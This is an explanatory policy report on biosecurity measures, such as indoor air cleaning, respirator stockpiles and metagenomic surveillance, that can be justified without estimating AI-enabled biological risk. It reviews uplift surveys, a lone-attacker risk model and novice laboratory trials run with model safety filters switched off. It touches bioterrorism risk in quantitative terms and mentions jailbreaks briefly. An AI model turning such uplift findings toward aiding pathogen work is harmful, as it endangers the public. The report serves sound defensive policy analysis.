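# Biosecurity measures that can be justified without estimating AI-enabled biological risk

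## What does it mean to justify a biosecurity measure without estimating AI risk?

Biosecurity is the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms. The word once meant only keeping pathogens and the means of growing them in authorised hands. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes how its meaning has slowly widened towards public health. In the wide sense, it covers outbreaks whether they start naturally, through a laboratory accident or on purpose.

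Artificial intelligence has made the risk of deliberate outbreaks harder to judge. General chatbots can explain laboratory work to people without training, and specialised design tools may extend what trained scientists can do. *AI uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm that comes from using AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) defines uplift in nearly the same way but requires the increase to be "measurable", and uplift is hard to measure.

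Experts disagree about how large the uplift is. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, an organisation that tracks the biological abilities of AI models, argues that the leading models already lower the barrier of expertise, because they provide parts of an expert's judgement on demand. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, reports an opposite view, that virus design is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do. The Federation's report draws on a roundtable of more than fifty experts in Washington in June 2025, where participants attributed part of the difficulty of estimating uplift to biology itself. Data are uneven, results vary with the setting, and much laboratory skill is tacit, so a good answer from a model may not lead to a result in the laboratory.

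Meanwhile, a government or charitable funder has to decide which defences to pay for. It could wait for better measurements, or it could agree in advance on steps to take if a concrete sign of danger appears. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a summary by the policy research institute RAND of a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, records strong support for such "if-then" rules. Both approaches depend on finding out what AI can do. A third option is to look for defences that would be worth having whatever AI can do.

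### The argument and its premises

An *agent-agnostic defence* works without anyone having to identify the pathogen or know whether it arose naturally, by accident or by design. Cleaner indoor air is the leading example, because a filter traps airborne particles regardless of what they contain. The *ordinary benefit* of a measure is the good it does in years without a pandemic, such as fewer colds, less flu, fewer missed days and better work or learning. A *no-regret measure* is one whose benefits against ordinary disease and other everyday harms at least equal its cost, so it is worth having even if no pandemic comes.

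With these terms the argument is short:

1. Some defences work against a pathogen whatever its origin.
2. Some of those defences repay their whole cost through the ordinary disease they prevent.
3. Therefore the decision to adopt them needs no probability of an AI-enabled attack.

The first premise is a claim about biology and engineering. It often appears alone, but it isn't enough to justify a measure, because the value of a defence that works whatever a pathogen's origin can still depend heavily on how probable the pathogen is. Suppose a health ministry considers stockpiling high-grade respirators. They would protect nurses from an engineered virus just as they would from a natural one, so the first premise holds. But the respirators go unused in a normal year, so whether they are worth buying depends on how often pandemics come. If natural and accidental pandemics are too rare to justify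 the cost, the decision depends on how likely an attack is, which is the estimate the ministry hoped to avoid.

A real proposal shows the same gap. In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Coller asks Congress for a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, with the budget of a national defence measure. Coller concedes that it "might sit unused for decades". The programme may well be worth its price, but Coller justifies it by the size of the threat, and describes that threat mostly in terms of AI.

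The second premise is also not enough by itself. A seasonal flu vaccine could repay its cost many times over and still offer little protection against a virus from another family. It would then be good health policy, but the case for calling it a defence against unknown threats would be modest.

The numbered version also assumes, without stating it, that a measure's protection against deliberate attack is worth zero or more. Otherwise, uncertainty about attacks could turn a good purchase into a bad one. The assumption seems safe for an air filter, but it could fail for a defence that pushed attackers towards a worse weapon or made officials complacent enough to drop other precautions. The conclusion also covers only whether to adopt a measure. A funder choosing between two measures that both repay their cost may still want to know which does more against an attack.

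### Where "no-regret" comes from

The phrase "no regrets" came to biosecurity from climate policy, where governments faced a similar dispute over a risk they could not yet estimate. All Our Yesterdays' *January 30, 1989*, a post on a climate-history blog, describes an early use by James Baker, the American secretary of state, in the first days of George H. W. Bush's presidency. Baker proposed steps that the country would want to take anyway for their other benefits. Gray and Rivkin's *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (1991), published in *Foreign Policy*, then set out the administration's international proposals under that name.

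The 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined "no regrets" measures precisely. They are measures whose benefits, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, equal or exceed their cost to society, excluding the benefits of slower warming. The summary also called them "measures worth doing anyway". This exclusion allowed people who disagreed about warming to agree about insulation. By the same test, a biosecurity measure is "no regrets" if its benefits, such as fewer colds and less flu, equal or exceed its cost to society, excluding the benefits of protection against pandemics.

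The climate debate also exposed some weaknesses in the idea that apply to biosecurity too. One is that a measure can have welcome side effects without being free of regret. Climate researchers call such effects co-benefits. According to Alfredsson's *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy*, the IPCC's definition requires only that a policy aimed at one objective helps with another, not that the help is worth as much as the policy costs. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) treated the health gains from cleaner outdoor air as the basis for a no-regrets policy that would bring advantages even if warming proved milder than projected. But the shared finding of the studies behind it was that these gains might offset "a substantial fraction" of the cost of cutting emissions. A later IPCC report, quoted by RenewEconomy, found that health gains could match or exceed the costs. A measure justified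 by its side benefits is no-regret only if they offset its full cost, and calculating that can involve putting a money value on a death avoided, which is contested.

A measure's benefits must be weighed against its costs, which analysts tend to undercount. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a section of its Third Assessment Report, reported that most costing studies had left out some external costs and some implementation costs. An analyst would make a similar mistake by counting the price of a classroom air filter but not its electricity, replacement parts and noise. The section also mentioned a stricter definition, not adopted in the climate literature, under which a no-regret policy must also not rule out a better option later. A school district's twenty-year commitment to one air-cleaning system might meet the usual definition but not this one.

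Economists raised a more basic objection, asking why nobody had already taken a measure that pays for itself. The 1995 summary reported agreement that energy efficiency could improve by perhaps 10 to 30 percent above the existing trend over two to three decades, at no net cost or at a profit. It added that such gains exist only where flaws in markets or institutions block them. Models that assume the economy is already efficient rule out these gains, because every cut in emissions would then cost something.

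In politics, "no regrets" could mean the least that governments should do or the most. The IPCC used it in the first sense, and named risk aversion and the precautionary principle among the reasons to do more. The Bush administration seems to have been closer to the second. According to All Our Yesterdays, it threatened to stay away from the Rio summit if the agreement included targets and timetables for emissions. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (Adler, Crews and colleagues, 2000) offered a free-market programme when many policymakers were calling for "precautionary" measures as insurance against warming.

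### How it differs from precaution and robustness

Precaution means acting because a harm cannot be ruled out. Like the no-regret argument, it doesn't require a probability, which is why people confuse the two. RAND (2026), in announcing a strategy against AI-enabled biological attack, reasons partly in this way when it warns that waiting until the risks are undeniable would leave a dangerous gap in protection, since some safeguards take years to build. This point about timing is serious, but the possible harm from AI is still the only reason for spending the money. If that harm turns out not to be real, the money will have bought little beyond reassurance. Precaution also gives poor guidance on how much to spend, because "cannot be ruled out" applies equally to a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

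A robust policy does acceptably across many different scenarios, even if it is the best choice in none of them. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind RAND's strategy, also describes the strategy as robust "across a range of future possibilities". Its nine measures include controls on access to AI tools and real-time monitoring of how people use AI models. In a future where AI adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, these two would cost money and inconvenience researchers for very little return. A planner might accept that loss in order to do tolerably well in the worse futures. A no-regret measure avoids this loss because it at least breaks even in the harmless future too.

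Usage in biosecurity is looser than this. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called early detection and incident response "no-regret" because they reduce the consequences of an attack across a range of threat scenarios. In the terms used here, that is robustness, since every scenario considered is a threat, and their argument doesn't show what benefit these measures bring if no threat appears. Detection can also give cause for regret, as the Federation's own example of BioWatch shows. This American programme, which samples city air for signs of a biological attack, has struggled with false alarms, often set off by microbes that occur there naturally. The alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated response.

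### A test with three levels

The claims made for different defences are easier to compare when each benefit has its own term. Let C be the full cost of a measure, O its ordinary benefit, N its expected benefit against natural and accidental pandemics, and D its expected benefit against deliberate attacks, all discounted to the present. A measure can then pay for itself at one of three levels:

- Level 1: O ≥ C
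- Level 2: O + N ≥ C
- Level 3: O + N + D ≥ C

A measure that passes at level 1 is a no-regret measure in the IPCC's sense. It also passes at every other level if N and D are not negative. The interesting measures are those that fail at level 1 but pass at a later level.

N and D are expected values, so each contains a probability. In a simple one-year version, N is the chance of a natural or accidental pandemic that year, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that loss the measure would prevent. For example, a hypothetical measure might cost 100 million dollars a year, return 70 million in ordinary benefit, and save 1 billion in any year when a pandemic struck. It fails level 1 by 30 million, but passes level 2 if the yearly chance of a natural or accidental pandemic is at least 3 percent. For someone who estimates that chance at 2 percent, N is only 20 million, so the other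 10 million must come from D. If an attack would do the same damage as a natural pandemic, this requires a yearly chance of attack of at least 1 percent, so people who disagree about AI risk may also disagree about whether to buy the measure.

Levels 1 and 2 both avoid an estimate of AI uplift, but level 2 requires an estimate of how often natural and accidental pandemics occur. That frequency is also uncertain, but it has a historical record behind it, whereas no record exists of AI-enabled pandemics. AI could also raise the rate of laboratory accidents, a possibility that the Federation's roundtable discussed. Level 2 can avoid estimating this effect by using the rate from before AI as a minimum. N may then be too low, which makes the test harder to pass, so passing it is stronger evidence that a measure is justified.

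Level 3 can be refined in a similar way. People attempted biological attacks long before chatbots existed, so part of D would remain even if uplift were zero. If that part alone is enough for a measure to break even, justifying the measure requires an estimate of the probability of attack, but not of how much AI adds to that probability.

### Who has made the case, and in what form

People who work on AI and biosecurity have made this argument in two main versions, which differ more than they appear to. The milder version lists ways to reduce the danger of an AI-assisted pandemic and observes that many of them, such as better ventilation in public spaces, are sensible public health measures anyway. Flu and other common respiratory viruses already do great harm every year, so measures that slow them have immediate benefits, and for these measures at least, progress in AI need not conflict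 with safety from it. This is close to a level 1 argument, though its proponents usually assert that the measures are worth their cost without showing it. The same lists also contain restrictions on laboratory tools, genetic data and AI models. These restrictions burden legitimate research and have much less ordinary benefit to offset this, so the public health argument does not justify them.

The stronger version is a case for broad defences: air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light and much better protective equipment. Its advocates reason that prevention and early warning only postpone a terrible pandemic, and that vaccines and drugs designed for a particular pathogen would arrive too late in the worst cases. They therefore favour defences that work against many pathogens from the first day. Filters and ultraviolet lamps also work without further attention once installed, whereas people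 have to put on a mask and wear it properly every time. Critics reply that vaccine development could become far faster, or that stopping an outbreak before it begins is still the best protection. However good the stronger version is, it belongs at level 2 or level 3, because it starts from the premise that there is a small but serious chance of a catastrophic pandemic in the coming decades, and somebody who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the rest.

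The 2026 article in War on the Rocks takes a third route. Its author, who uses AI to engineer biological molecules and studies how viruses jump between species, takes a position between predicting an AI-designed supervirus and dismissing the risk outright. The article argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent wholly new ones. It cites a Stanford experiment in which an AI model designed viruses that do not infect humans, and every viable design was at least 92 percent identical to a virus found in nature. It concludes that the "cornerstone" of defence against AI-designed viruses is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific measures added.

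This resembles the no-regret argument, because readiness for known viruses is worth having without any AI. But it extends to designed viruses only if they stay close to natural ones, and that is an estimate of what AI can do. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at a British think tank, rejects the underlying intuition, telling the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "we can do worse than nature." If Moulange is right, a stock of vaccines against familiar viruses could lose much of its value when it was most needed. The case for a filter that catches airborne particles by size depends less on whether he is right, because the filter doesn't have to recognise the virus.

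## How uncertain are the estimates of AI's contribution to biological risk?

A funder considering a no-regret measure can ignore D, the expected benefit against deliberate attacks, and especially the part of D that exists only because of AI. Estimating that part requires going from a model's score on a biology test, which researchers can measure well, to the number of people AI-assisted attacks would kill in an average year, which nobody has observed. Since 2025 researchers have tried this with surveys, a numerical model and laboratory trials. Their central estimates are closer together than one would expect from the public debate, but the ranges around them are very wide.

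### From a test score to a death toll

Estimating AI's contribution to biological risk from a model's test score takes four steps. An analyst first estimates how much better a person would do in a real laboratory with the model's help, then uses that to guess how many more people could make a dangerous pathogen. The analyst then estimates what share of those people would try in a given year and escape detection, and finally how many people would die if an attack set off an epidemic.

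Novices using an AI model can perform much worse than the model does alone. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on it. The latest models score between 55 and 61 percent on their own, but novices who took the test with a model's help reached only 28 percent. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models. Even so, the gap appeared on a written test that didn't require anyone to handle equipment.

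There is very little evidence about how often people who could carry out a biological attack attempt one. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. She argues that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back.

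Because these quantities multiply, their errors do too. Suppose an analyst could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction on each of four numbers. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine in either direction at the same level of confidence. If all four numbers are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. Independence isn't a safe assumption, since an analyst who overestimates AI's help in the laboratory may well overestimate attackers' interest in using it.

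### What experts and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, was then the largest study of expert views on the question. Researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios about the abilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

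The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, or roughly one in three centuries. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI were to match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The survey also covered safeguards. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their leading models' inner workings private and protected the models against "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert therefore thought that these measures could undo most of the increase.

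Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but when SecureBio and the Institute tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already done so by April 2025. A forecaster who learns that AI passed a test years early may decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed, so the experts would not necessarily now put the risk at 1.5 percent.

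A later survey by the same institute gives some support to that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after the o3 result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, though under a slightly broader definition that also counted an outbreak if it did a trillion dollars of damage.

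A quarter of these forecasters put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, so the lower and upper quartiles differ by a factor of 200. The hypothetical measure in the three-level test needed a yearly chance of attack of at least 1 percent to pay for itself. Even if all of the forecast risk came from attacks, the median forecaster would reject that measure and a quarter of the group would adopt it.

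### A model of lone attackers

A survey median does not show the reasoning behind it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, sets out the reasoning as arithmetic. Its model covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It leaves out states, and also agents such as anthrax, which Righetti thinks need a separate analysis.

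Righetti's estimate uses six quantities. The first three are the number of people at each level of education, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the share who would get past the police and other obstacles. The other three are the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow.

AI mainly changes the share of people who could make a virus. Righetti assumes a future system that raises this share from about 1 to 11 percent among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that can also help to plan an attack. Among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the share rises from 20 to 40 percent. Willingness to try doubles among people without such doctorates, but stays below one in ten million a year. Righetti assumes that, with or without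 the system, about one attempt in five becomes an epidemic (range 10 to 40 percent) and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people (range 100,000 to 10 million).

The results below assume no new safeguards. The brackets hold 90 percent ranges.

| Righetti's estimates | Baseline | With the assumed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
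| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges widen from row to row. In the baseline column, the top is about 18 times the bottom for the number of capable people, 70 times for the chance of an epidemic and 240 times for deaths.

The assumed system adds an average of 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti values these deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. Under OpenAI's safety framework, damage of about $100 billion counts as severe harm. In the model, about 99 years out of 100 have no such epidemic, and the remaining year has one that may kill millions.

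The figures for deaths are also medians, but a funder comparing costs with benefits needs the mean. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published ranges fairly well, the mean for the AI case is about four times the median, because rare outcomes with very high death tolls raise the mean much more than the median. A funder who accepted all of Righetti's inputs but used the median would therefore underestimate expected deaths by about a factor of four.

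Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent without AI to 0.6 percent with it, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Their estimates of deaths with AI ranged from 550 to 250,000 a year. The reviewers had presumably seen Righetti's figures, so their agreement supports those figures less than independent estimates would. Righetti's estimate also depends heavily on the future system's abilities, and would rise to 50,000 deaths a year if the system also helped attackers find new viruses.

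### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Righetti defined the 10-point rise as something a randomised trial could detect, and one large trial of this kind now exists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment that Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

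The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Participants worked individually on a set of tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. They had a stated goal for each task but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

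Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These counts are small, and one more success in the AI group would have made them equal.

The trial rules out less than this result suggests. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

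The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect in between. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is about 86 percent. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

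Other results also fit a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI kept cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 63 percent of those without. But these advantages did not last to the end of the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely.

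Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's would be. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Other studies of novices give mixed results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Ten people are too few to show whether ChatGPT helped, and staff assisted those who got stuck.

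The effect appears much larger for computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the interval from Active Site's trial. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed such studies in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. They advise against comparing the effect sizes directly, because a correct answer and a finished experiment are different outcomes.

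### How forecasters revised their views

Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The median prediction was that 12 percent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. Virologists' predictions were furthest from the results, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, while superforecasters' were closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent.

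Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Such a small change after such a large surprise suggests that most forecasters regard novices' laboratory skill as only one part of the danger.

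Parry and colleagues then described a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold gain in the success rate roughly doubled the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, risk rises sevenfold when an extra tenth of science graduates become able to make a virus. The scenarios differ, since Righetti's also includes help with planning and covers only lone attackers. Even so, people who agreed about the result of a trial could disagree widely about what it implied for the risk.

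The second round of forecasts was also much less spread out than the first. By then the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some of the new agreement may be conformity.

### Why the models helped so little

How long the weak result will stay true depends partly on its cause. One explanation is that written advice cannot replace practice. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

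Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect, so inexperience was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models recommended the wrong materials, and Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models' answers often looked plausible but were wrong.

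If clumsiness was the main obstacle, a better chatbot would not have helped much. Newer models can correct wrong advice, though, and Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a 2026 model that makes the right recommendations where a mid-2025 model made the wrong ones. Nobody in the new analysis had to carry out the advice, so it is evidence only about the advice itself.

The models in the trial are out of date. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several more generations, and no research group seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

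Evidence of this kind tends to arrive late. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers notes that the trial took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four leading models while it was running. The researcher proposes a new trial every six months. The researcher also notes that the trial addressed only one threat, an untrained person working alone, and may have understated what models can do in practice, because people take time to learn to use them and others later build better tools around them.

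Forecasts are a poor substitute for newer trials. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach only 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But forecasters have overestimated AI in the laboratory and, in the Institute's first survey, underestimated it on the virology test.

The published trials also don't measure how much AI helps trained people. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. Scientists may gain more from AI than beginners do because they can recognise wrong answers. METR's post calls for work on studies of experts to begin now, but warns that they will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

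### Sceptics and the rising scores

Sceptics' main argument is about motive. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. Transformer adds that those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If willing attackers are that rare, giving more people the ability to attack might not raise the risk much. Manheim still finds it very worrying that nobody can say how far away the worst engineered pathogens are.

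SecureBio starts from what the models can do. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines several biology tests into one score. Scores have generally risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below older ones because they refuse dangerous questions. SecureBio accepts that real harm requires physical work. But in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who write for SecureBio, call inexperience weak protection because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

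These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps in the chain. An index of test scores doesn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. The historical record comes from a time when very few people had both the wish and the skill to cause one, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if the skill became common. In Righetti's model, almost nobody wants to attack, but the risk still rises sevenfold because the number of capable people rises elevenfold.

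The dispute therefore depends largely on how willing the newly capable people would be to attempt an attack. Righetti puts this at well under one in ten million a year, but if the true figure were ten times lower, most of the estimated extra deaths would disappear. A laboratory trial could not show which figure is right, no matter how large it was or how new its models were.

### Accidents

The survey figures do not separate attacks from accidents. Parry and colleagues count an outbreak as human-caused whether someone released the pathogen on purpose or it escaped from a laboratory. Their 0.3 percent therefore combines the risk of attacks, which the three-level test covers under D, with the risk of accidents, which it covers under N, the expected benefit against natural and accidental pandemics.

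AI may also be changing the risk of accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will increase the amount and speed of biological work and draw in more people, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work at the edges of the normal safety rules. Laboratory accidents are frequent and usually minor, but more work with dangerous organisms means more chances for a serious one.

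Level 2 treats the historical rate of accidents as a minimum. This assumption would fail if AI made laboratories safer, for instance by catching mistakes before they caused harm. An analyst can avoid this question by counting only natural pandemics. The measure must then be justified by a smaller benefit, but the result no longer depends on what AI does in laboratories.

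## Which defences work against a pathogen of any origin?

Most defences that work against a pathogen of any origin block its route to people. An airborne virus has to travel in small particles from one person's airways, through the air of a room, to another person's lungs. A filter can catch those particles even if nobody has seen that virus before.

Medical defences have to match the pathogen. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise part of a particular germ, a drug interferes with a step in its growth, and a targeted test looks for a known genetic sequence. All three can fail against a pathogen that is new or has changed enough, and the disease keeps spreading while scientists study it.

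A defence that blocks one route of transmission works only against pathogens that use that route. An air filter does not stop cholera, which spreads through water, or Zika, which spreads mainly through mosquitoes. So people who say a defence works against "any pathogen" usually mean any pathogen that spreads in a certain way.

### The four-pillars proposal

The four pillars of biodefence is a proposed strategy based entirely on blocking routes of infection. Preparing vaccines and drugs for each known family of viruses makes sense for natural outbreaks, but a determined attacker might use something those preparations don't cover. Because it is difficult to list every threat in advance, the strategy relies on limits that all pathogens share. A pathogen must enter the body to do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe must also spread widely and make people ill, so it should be possible to detect.

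The first pillar is protective equipment, mainly respirators for essential workers. The second is "biohardening", or making the air in buildings safe to breathe with filters, ultraviolet light and, in an emergency, improvised materials. The third is early detection, and the fourth is medical treatment designed after scientists identify the threat. The first three are meant to keep power, water and food supplies running until treatments are ready. They focus on airborne threats because people have to keep breathing, whereas rich countries already control most disease that spreads through water.

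The proposal's advocates think the first three pillars might give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion, but they do not count colds or flu among the benefits. Each defence therefore still needs the three-level test. Only cleaner air seems to have a published analysis that applies such a test. The levels given here are the author's judgements, supported by rough arithmetic where possible.

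### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or inactivate airborne pathogens. They work only if the pathogen stays in shared indoor air long enough for the equipment to act on it, so they protect people less during face-to-face conversation. The usual measure is equivalent air changes per hour, the number of room volumes of pathogen-free air that the equipment supplies each hour. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of extreme biological threats, recommends equipment for 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in all workplaces that vital services depend on.

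This equipment can run every day, and colds and flu also spread through indoor air, so cleaner air is the main candidate for level 1. Whether it qualifies depends on how many infections the equipment prevents in real buildings and how much it costs to run.

### Respirator stockpiles

A respirator seals against the face, so air passes through the filter instead of leaking round the edges. The disposable N95, the most familiar kind, in theory blocks 95 percent of fine particles. But *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites measurements of 79 to 90 percent for coronavirus particles when people wear an N95 correctly, and 57 to 86 percent when they wear it loosely.

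An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubbery half-mask with replaceable filters. A well-fitted one typically lets in less than one particle in a hundred. If it filters exhaled air equally well, and both an infected and a healthy person wear one, the reductions multiply and only about one particle in 10,000 gets through. Many models release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, so Patel and colleagues specify filtered exhalation.

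Respirators protect against any pathogen that enters through the airways, as long as people wear them properly and have somewhere safe to take them off to eat and sleep.

Reusable respirators are cheaper to stockpile than disposable ones because each worker needs far fewer. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimates that a pandemic stockpile for health workers serving one million people would cost $74,000 to $127,000 a year with reusable elastomeric respirators, and $512,000 to $1 million a year with disposable N95s if staff use a new one for every patient contact. The elastomeric stockpile would hold about 10,600 respirators and the N95 stockpile about 6.1 million. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer, would cost more than $18 million.

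A stockpile for essential workers outside health care would be larger. The four-pillars proposal suggests 30 million respirators for the United States at a total cost below $500 million, or less than $17 each. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a typical price of $20 to $40. At that price the same stockpile would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion, so the proposal's estimate depends on a bulk discount or a cheaper design.

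A stockpile of reusable respirators has little ordinary benefit. The National Academies point out that these respirators are standard equipment in many industries, so a government could pass some of its stock to factories before it expired. That would reduce the cost of replacing the stock but wouldn't prevent much disease, so a stockpile probably fails level 1.

Level 2 looks much easier to pass. If 30 million respirators last ten years in storage, they cost $60 million to $120 million a year, excluding warehousing. Gopal and colleagues estimate that a natural pandemic kills at least a million people about once every 33 years, a yearly chance of 3 percent. To break even, the stockpile would have to prevent $2 billion to $4 billion in harm in each such pandemic. Righetti values each death prevented at roughly $8 million, so the stockpile would need to prevent 250 to 500 deaths, a tiny fraction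 of the more than one million that Covid-19 caused in the United States.

The calculation may overstate the stockpile's benefit, because not every past pandemic was respiratory and a stockpile saves nobody if officials fail to distribute it in time. But the stockpile would still be justified if it were several times less useful than calculated. Natural outbreaks have already created demand for respirators. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the American national stockpile supplied more than 85 million disposable ones, according to the National Academies.

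### Metagenomic surveillance

Metagenomic surveillance means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, and searching the results for a new pathogen. A targeted test can find only the pathogens its designers chose. With metagenomic data, analysts can also notice a sequence that is quickly becoming more common, even if it matches nothing in reference databases.

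The method works only if the pathogen carries DNA or RNA, infected people shed enough of it where somebody is sampling, and somebody recognises what the sequence means. It also needs a very large amount of sequencing, because human viruses make up only a minute share of the genetic material in sewage. Patel and colleagues recommend 145 billion short reads (small fragments of sequence) a day from aircraft toilet waste at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer reads a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

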